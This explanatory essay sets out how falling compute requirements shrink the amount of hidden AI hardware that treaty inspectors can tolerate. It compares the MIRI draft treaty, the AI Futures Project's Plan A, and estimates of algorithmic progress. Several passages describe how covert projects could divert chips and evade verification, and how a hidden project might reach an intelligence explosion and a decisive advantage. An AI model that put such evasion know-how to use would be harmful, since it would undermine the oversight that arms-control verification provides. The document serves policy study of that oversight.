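# Algorithmic Progress and the Shrinking Significant Quantity of AI Compute

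## What is a significant quantity of AI compute, and why would it shrink?

The significant quantity of AI compute is the amount of computing capacity that, if missing from the accounts of an international AI agreement, would leave inspectors unable to rule out a dangerous use. "Compute" means the processing power used to build and run AI systems. Several groups have drafted agreements under which governments would limit AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on, and anyone operating such an agreement has to decide how many chips can go missing before it matters. That number falls over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. A number of missing chips that is harmless when governments sign may therefore be enough for a dangerous project some years later.

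The term "significant quantity" comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the agency's definition as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

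### Compute, FLOP and chips

An AI model gets most of its abilities from training, a long calculation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on a very large body of examples. The size of that calculation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. In 2025, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, or a million billion billion operations, cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that wants the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) halted until someone knows how to do it safely.

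The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* counts the world's AI hardware this way. A newer chip that runs three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. Better hardware therefore reduces the number of chips somebody would have to hide for a given capacity, even if algorithms don't improve.

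### Why negotiators would count chips

Governments would like to limit capability, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet. MIRI argues that by the time testers can examine a model, it may be too late to contain it. Training compute can stand in for capability because developers can estimate it before a run begins and outsiders can check it by monitoring the hardware. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also use a limit on training compute as a proxy in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They write that states might ideally let a project go ahead once an international body had approved the case for its safety, but that the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for anyone to say what such a case would contain.

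Chips are also unusually easy to track. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing on how outsiders could check what AI developers do, argues first that advanced AI requires computing power. Few firms can make the hardware, a bottleneck that algorithms don't have. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

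Chip accounting starts with the AI chips that factories are known to have made and subtracts those that owners have declared, that inspectors have located, or that have been destroyed or worn out. The remainder is unaccounted compute. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors might verify these figures, explicitly as a demonstration of feasibility and not a recommendation. States would report the location, specification and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Inspectors would then visit a data centre, pick identifiers at random from the declared list, and ask the operator to produce those chips. At the factories, they would put instruments on the production machines and monitor material purchases and outgoing shipments. Some of these methods are low-tech, such as in-person chip counts, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026)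 of verification methods compares to the inspections under START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons.

No ledger of this size will balance exactly. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of those to the company that owned them. A one percent error in the total is about 200,000 chips. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance, an amount of unaccounted compute that they accept without raising an alarm. The treaty can only work if that tolerance is no larger than the significant quantity.

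The weakness of this approach is that compute tracks capability only roughly. A model trained with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained on more compute, which MIRI lists first among the limitations of its own thresholds. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error falls as training compute grows, but they hold for fixed algorithms and data quality, and both have been changing.

### How many chips is that?

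How much compute is significant depends on the danger in question. Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and training an existing model further takes less. If a dangerous model has already been built and somebody has a copy, the significant quantity is whatever it takes to run it. A treaty would then have to control the running of models as well as their training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Koopmanschap and Barten use a similar idea, the "compute threshold" above which a violation becomes possible, and its value also depends on which violation is meant.

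The activity used here is training from scratch a model as capable as the best that 10²⁴ FLOP could produce on the day the treaty took effect. The 10²⁴ figure is a reference point, not a claim about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues picked it for their draft treaty because they thought it lay below the dangerous level. Other activities would have different starting values, and the compute they need might fall at different rates.

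Going from a total in FLOP to a number of chips takes one line:

N = C / (p × u × T)

N is the number of chips, and C is the total FLOP of the training run. p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is the utilisation, or the share of that peak the run achieves, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

MIRI says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 63 million seconds, so the 16 chips together must perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 990 trillion each. The commentary in the draft treaty assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform 1,980 trillion operations a second, at 50 percent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Because 990 trillion is also the H100's full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a reader could easily mistake the estimate for one that assumes perfect utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic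 at 50 percent utilisation, the job would take four years, twice as long.

Time matters just as much, and it is the one term that engineering cannot settle, because it depends on how long a covert project (a secret effort on chips missing from the accounts) could run before somebody noticed. With MIRI's assumptions about speed and utilisation, the formula gives:

| Training compute | H100-equivalents for a one-year run | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run |
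|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 130 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 13,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 130,000 |

These are lower bounds in some respects, because the formula covers a single successful run and leaves out failed attempts and earlier experiments. It also assumes that the chips can exchange data fast enough to work as one machine, which is harder when they are in different buildings.

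Now let C fall. Call the annual efficiency factor g, the number by which the compute needed for a fixed capability is divided each year. If chip speed, utilisation and the length of the run stay the same, the number of chips falls in step:

N after t years = N today / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, and conclude that the size of the chip cluster inspectors need to watch also drops threefold every year. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster fall. At g = 3, the 32 chips in the first row become 11 after one year and fewer than 4 after two. After a little more than three years, a single H100 running for a year would be enough.

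A higher starting value adds less time than one might expect. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and both Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, a difference that algorithmic progress at g = 3 would make up in a little over six years.

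Baker remarked in 2023 that a compute threshold would ideally be updated as algorithms became more efficient, so that it continued to cover the same high-risk development. But finding the smaller quantities of hardware covered by a lower threshold may be harder than changing the number in a treaty.

### The MIRI draft and Plan A

No treaty of this kind is in force. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The most significant result, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not cover counting chips. The detailed proposals for such a treaty come from outside government, and two of them explain how it would work much more fully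 than the rest.

The MIRI draft, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, is written as a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, where post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more compute than the new limit.

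These limits were low even when MIRI proposed them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI reasons that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model by the time any treaty takes effect than it does now.

The hardware rules follow from the training rules. Any set of linked or co-located chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. The threshold of 16 is a compromise, since very few private individuals own that much hardware, but MIRI concedes that 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".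 Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of under 100 chips would be quite difficult to find.

The limit does slow training. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s, which the draft allows, could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴, and MIRI thinks a run of that unprecedented length might be detected. But the time needed to match a given model falls by a factor of g each year. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same 16 chips could match the original 10²⁴-FLOP model in 243 days for a run started one year into the treaty, and in 81 days for one started after two years. This is a large part of why the draft restricts research on algorithms. The draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds or the cluster size immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the change needs the consent of both the United States and China.

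The other scheme, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), starts from nearly the opposite premise about compute. It is a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. They then let the amount of compute grow. AI continues to advance under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together, pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and reaches superintelligence around 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

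Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for what investigators might find later. By the formula, that many chips could perform almost 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, nearly fifty thousand times the MIRI limit.

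Both groups take the danger very seriously, but they differ this much because they have different activities in mind. MIRI wants to stop anyone from training even a moderately large new model. The AI Futures Project asks how long a hidden project would take to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and win a decisive advantage over everyone else. Alexander writes that, by the group's calculation, a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need more than a decade to do this.

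That decade depends on algorithms too. One of the plan's authors explains in the same discussion that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, so the plan relies on more chips for progress and holds back algorithmic research. Even so, Alexander does not expect the deal to last indefinitely. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that a deal between governments that distrust each other becomes impossible once dangerous AI can be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns, since either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He would want both governments to get what they need from the deal before then, within a decade or two.

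## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability been falling?

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling range from about 3× to 60× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes the whole range. A hundredfold fall takes a little over four years at 3× and less than 14 months at 60×, which matters a great deal over the life of a treaty.

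The disagreement comes partly from limited data and partly from people using "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, separates them in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute.

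Anyone can measure catch-up progress by using release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute to see how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier one. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because a direct comparison of 2012 and 2025 methods at the largest scale would require training a model with 2012 methods and a 2025 compute budget. Nobody has done this, so researchers train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

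Catch-up may well be the faster of the two, because later developers know that the goal is attainable, sometimes learn how the first developer got there, and can train on the first model's output. The catch-up rate is also the one that matters for a significant quantity based on a fixed capability, since a covert project would be repeating something that others had done, or could have done, by the day the treaty took effect.

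### Two ways of measuring it

The simpler method takes a score on some test and finds the first model that reached it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. It plots these models' training compute, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates and fits a line. If the line drops by a factor of ten each year, g is 10.

This method doesn't require a theory of how compute produces capability, but it does require a given score to mean the same thing two years apart. It also requires good compute figures, which for many commercial models are outsiders' estimates. Errors in those figures don't cancel out, because an estimate that is far too low is likely to set a record for least compute and make the decline look faster. An estimate that is far too high is left out of the trend, unless it belongs to the first model to reach the score.

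The other method is to fit an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this one:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability and F its training compute in FLOP. k measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures how good the methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the annual efficiency factor is

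g = exp(Δb / k)

Ho and colleagues needed a scale of capability that would last, because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on a single scale, where a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)).

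The main weakness of this estimate is its sensitivity to k. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in k causes a large error in g. The Llama and Llama 2 families give k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply rates of 5× and 4× a year respectively, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a rate of 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs, and the average is based on only twelve models. The equation also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a mistake.

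### What the measurements show

The threefold figure in the MIRI draft comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They looked at how well 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law in which each year multiplies the effective size of a model, and of its training data, by a constant factor. They tried about 90 versions of the law and kept one of those that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

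On this evidence, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7× reduction each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3× down to 1.8× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives roughly 2–6× a year, based on a 2024 study.

That figure is now out of date. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Its data also end before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024.

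Most estimates from 2025 are higher. Ho and colleagues' main figure is 6× a year. They also regressed capability on compute and release date together and got 20×, with a 95 percent interval of 7× to 40×. Developers were buying more compute and improving their methods at the same time, so it is difficult to separate the two effects with a regression. When they instead estimated k from every model in the dataset, ignoring date, they got 2.7× or 3.5×, depending on which models they followed over time. They expect these figures to be too low, because this method attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. They also drew lines through the models that used the least compute in each of ten bands of capability. The slopes ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

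*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Within a family of models built by the same methods, ten times the compute makes that length about 2.8 times as long. Task lengths have grown faster than the growth in compute would explain, and the excess implies algorithmic progress of 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2× to 37×. This estimate includes some post-training, and completing software tasks is closer to useful work than predicting text is. But the link between compute and task length comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

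Scher used the line method on models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to lines with more models was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. After considering the other literature, he settled on 20× a year for catch-up progress, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

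Anson Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026) and called it "pretty shoddy". His guess, with post-training included, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. As a check that doesn't require fitting curves across dozens of models, he also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The newer model used about as much training compute and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That comparison implies 2× to 5× a year.

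*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest dataset, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fits their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using separate terms for compute, date and developer. Between the first and last periods in the data, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

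The decline looks faster when measured by the models in the same dataset that used the least compute. Among major developers, the minimum compute needed to score 15 percent, adjusted for guessing, fell fifty-fold from January 2023 to the end of the period, or about 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or several tens of times a year. The same dataset can therefore give a rate near the bottom or the top of the range, depending on whether one follows the typical developer or the model that used the least compute.

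| Source | Evidence | Compute needed falls each year by | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation, 231 models, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation, k from three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across lines |
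| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Equation, length of software tasks | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Equation with developer effects, 809 models | 3.5× (shared progress only) | Not given as a yearly range |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

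The rate also depends on the skill. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates it at 2.5× to 3.5× for text prediction and tests such as MMLU, and above 10× for mathematics and coding. Mertens and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, with shared progress of 11-fold on a hard mathematics test and 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. If a treaty targeted hacking ability, for example, the compute needed might fall faster than if it targeted general knowledge.

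### An example: two Qwen models

The arithmetic is easy to follow for a single pair. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher adds 10 percent for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Its training took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh of the earlier model's compute, and it did better on the tests. If that pace held for a full year, g would be 11 raised to the power 12/7.5, or about 46.

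Part of the gain comes from reasoning. The newer model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while the older one generated 8.5 million. But the two base models, before reasoning training, also scored very close to each other on a separate set of tests, so a large saving remains even without reasoning.

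This is still only one pair of models, and Scher picked it partly because both were near the record for efficiency when they came out. It shows that a large company with access to its own earlier models can cut compute tenfold within a year, but not that such savings are typical.

### Reasons to doubt the high estimates

One unusual model can badly distort a trend line fitted to only half a dozen. In Scher's data, the first model to reach 45 on the index was xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later, seemingly with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used much more compute than others needed, not because anyone had found a tenfold improvement in that week. The line for this threshold implies that the compute needed fell 30,000× a year, which raises the weighted average. Without this threshold, that average drops from 57× to about 25×,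 while the median stays near 16×.

One critic attributed the whole result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median did not change, and the critic conceded the point. Scher also removed the record-setting models one at a time, and most of the lines stayed steep. I think the median is the safer number.

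Missing early models also bias the lines. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the dataset to reach every threshold up to 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a usable compute estimate or a score. GPT-4 used far more compute than a score of 5 or 10 required, so the lines for those thresholds start too high and fall too steeply. Scher gave the lowest thresholds less weight for this reason.

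Developers may also be training for the tests. Developers of later models have had more chance to do so, and some test questions leak into training data. Both would make progress look faster than it is. Scher acknowledges this limitation. Ho and colleagues checked for it by comparing benchmarks whose results the large laboratories publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With their average k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. That would matter for a rate measured over a few months, but over two or three years it would not raise the rate from 3× to 16×.

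Most of the compute figures leave out post-training. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of these models, though Grok 4 is an exception. Leaving out the compute a model uses while answering is more serious, since a reasoning model in effect trades training compute for running compute. Scher replies that the absolute cost is usually small, and cites a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is a fair answer for a single attack, but a weaker one for a covert project that wants to run thousands of AI researchers around the clock, which could need more chips to run the models than to train them.

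Differences between laboratories are the hardest to correct for. The 2024 equation assumes that every developer has the same methods on any given date, and Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could bias the result in either direction, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues find that, among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within one company, the models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. When an efficient developer enters the data late, its arrival looks like progress in a trend line fitted to the models that needed the least compute for a given capability.

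Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose. Someone studying the pace of invention should remove it. A treaty inspector needs to know the least compute that could produce a dangerous model, and if a covert project can obtain the best developer's methods, the inspector should use that developer's efficiency.

Most of these objections lower the estimate of catch-up progress from 60×, but not as far as 3×. The critic who disputed Scher's method agreed that 3× is too low because it ignores post-training. For a treaty, 10× is a reasonable middle case, with 3× as a slow case and 20× or more as a fast one that planners can't dismiss. None of the measurements includes a model released in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the group's work through September 2026, contains no newer estimate of the overall rate.

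### Scher's forecast for September 2026

Scher used his 20× estimate to make a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher forecast that a year later, the model needing the least training compute to reach 65 would take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be between 1.9 × 10²² and 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 12.7-fold fall, so the two nearly agreed on this point.

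The index has changed since Scher wrote, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, to leave room for better models. Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards longer, more independent tasks in June, and revised it again before the forecast fell due.

The nearest substitute is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's own score on the new scale, which Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page listed as 32.9 in April 2026. That month, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported a score of 37 for Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time. A much smaller model had therefore passed DeepSeek's within seven months.

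Artificial Analysis gives no training compute for the Qwen model, but the six-operations rule lets us estimate it from the number of training tokens. The model would meet Scher's central forecast only if Alibaba trained it on at most about 10.6 trillion tokens, well below the 18 trillion it used for Qwen2.5. Compute would exceed the upper end of the forecast interval only if Alibaba used more than 105 trillion. If Alibaba used about as much data as for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fivefold fall in six and a half months, or about 19× a year.

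On this reading, the outcome very probably fell inside Scher's interval, and the central forecast remains unconfirmed. But the reading depends on 32.9 being the right bar, which is somewhat doubtful because DeepSeek's score halved under the new version while the top scores fell by about a third. Had it fallen in proportion, the bar would be 45. In April, the smallest Qwen3.5 model at that level had 17 billion active parameters, and training it on 18 trillion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just inside the upper limit. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a model with 27 billion parameters had reached 52, but the forecast can't be settled at the higher bar without that model's training compute.

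Models with the same index score can also differ in ability. Qwen3.5 27B and a version of GPT-5 both scored 42 on the index, but on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis links this gap to model size, since larger models store more knowledge. If a dangerous use depends on broad factual knowledge, the compute it needs may be falling more slowly than the compute needed for a given index score.

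A forecast on a more stable scale would have been easier to settle. Epoch AI maintains a version of the combined scale that Ho and colleagues built, and its *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists that model at 144. Someone could repeat Scher's test by checking how little compute a model needs to reach 144 a year from now.

### The cost of running a model

A project that already has a copy of a dangerous model needs only enough compute to run it. Prices are the main evidence of how fast that amount has been falling. Scher found that the price per token at a fixed index score fell by 37× a year at the median and 82× on his weighted average. OpenAI has called 40× a reasonable estimate, and Epoch AI found 9×, 40× and 900× for three levels of capability.

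Price per token is misleading when newer models use more tokens. Scher estimates that running the full set of tests cost about $3.40 with Qwen2.5-72B and about $38 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B was eleven times cheaper to train. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem in *Price of Progress* (2025) by pricing the whole test, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year.

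Some of the fall in market prices comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers rather than algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues restricted the comparison to open models, which anyone can host, and divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the hardware part as 1.3× and the algorithmic part as 3.22× on a test of graduate-level science. A covert project can use only as many chips as it can hide, so the algorithmic figure of about 3× is a better guide than market prices to how fast the compute it needs to run a model of fixed ability falls.

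## Do efficiency gains help a small covert project as much as a large laboratory?

Some efficiency gains help a large laboratory far more than a small covert project, while others help the small project more. Some of the methods behind recent progress save a larger share of compute in big training runs, so the industry's average rate of progress can overstate the gains for a project with few chips. But a small project can use carefully filtered training data, train on the outputs of stronger models, and start from a copy of a model that someone else paid to train.

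An efficiency gain is scale-dependent if it grows with the amount of training compute. Suppose a new method needs 10²³ FLOP to do what the old one did with 10²⁴. If the gain is the same at every scale, a project with only 10²¹ FLOP also gets ten times as much out of its compute. If the gain instead grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, as in the best-studied case, that project gets only 1.7 times as much, while a laboratory using 10²⁵ FLOP gets 60 times as much.

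### The Transformer's growing lead

The best-studied case is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which displaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. An LSTM processes text one word at a time, while a Transformer processes all the words of a passage at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation.

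They began with ablations, putting an old component back into a modern model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, no single component made a twofold difference. A newer way of encoding the positions of words saved 1.44×, and a better way of normalising the numbers inside the model saved 1.87×. The savings also overlapped. Four changes together saved only 1.33×, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 3.55×. Everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, came to 7.9× at this scale. Adding published estimates for what they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

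They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A / Cᵅ

Loss is the error in predicting text, 1.9 is the part of it that no model could remove, C is training compute, and A is a constant. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Its lead grows as C to the power 0.39 (0.093 / 0.067 − 1), which gives the factor of 2.4 per tenfold increase in compute. The lead was 7.9× in Transformer runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29× at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The first version of the paper reported these leads as 6.3× and 26×.

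The only other strongly scale-dependent change they identified was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Developers who followed a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues trained models that were too large on too little text. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla corrected this mistake, which had reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs but more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer gives a 352× gain, the better division of compute 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, for a combined gain of roughly 3,360×. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, gave 91 percent in its summary of the study's first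 version, which went up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The experimental runs stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP, so these totals depend on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in slope has a large effect over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Their abstract at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave 6,930× for the same period, about twice the current figure. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and never did the same for LSTMs, so the LSTM curve may understate how well LSTMs can perform at scale.

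At 2017 compute levels, the curves imply a 77-fold lead, reassuringly close to the 60-fold figure that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. The evidence that the lead grows is still much better than the evidence for its current size.

The gains from other methods may also grow with compute. The MIT study assigns a constant 2× gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

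### Why the baseline matters

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that trains larger mixture-of-experts Transformers every year without changing anything else. Its models become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

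For a treaty, efficiency gains should be measured from the methods available when it takes effect. Those already include the Transformer, so a covert project can't gain from that advance again. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than MIRI's threefold rate suggests, because part of the measured progress came from laboratories applying the same methods at increasing scale.

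This is a fair criticism of the 3× figure, which comes from an equation fitted to models of growing size. It applies much less to Scher's trend lines, which track the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. A bigger budget does not reduce that amount. If the least compute anyone needs for a given score falls 16× in a year, then, measurement error aside, somebody has found better methods, better data or a better model to copy.

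### Progress in very small models

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, gives an unusually clear view of progress at small scale. Entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 from 2019. They must reach a fixed loss on a fixed body of text as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Every record comes with its code and training curve.

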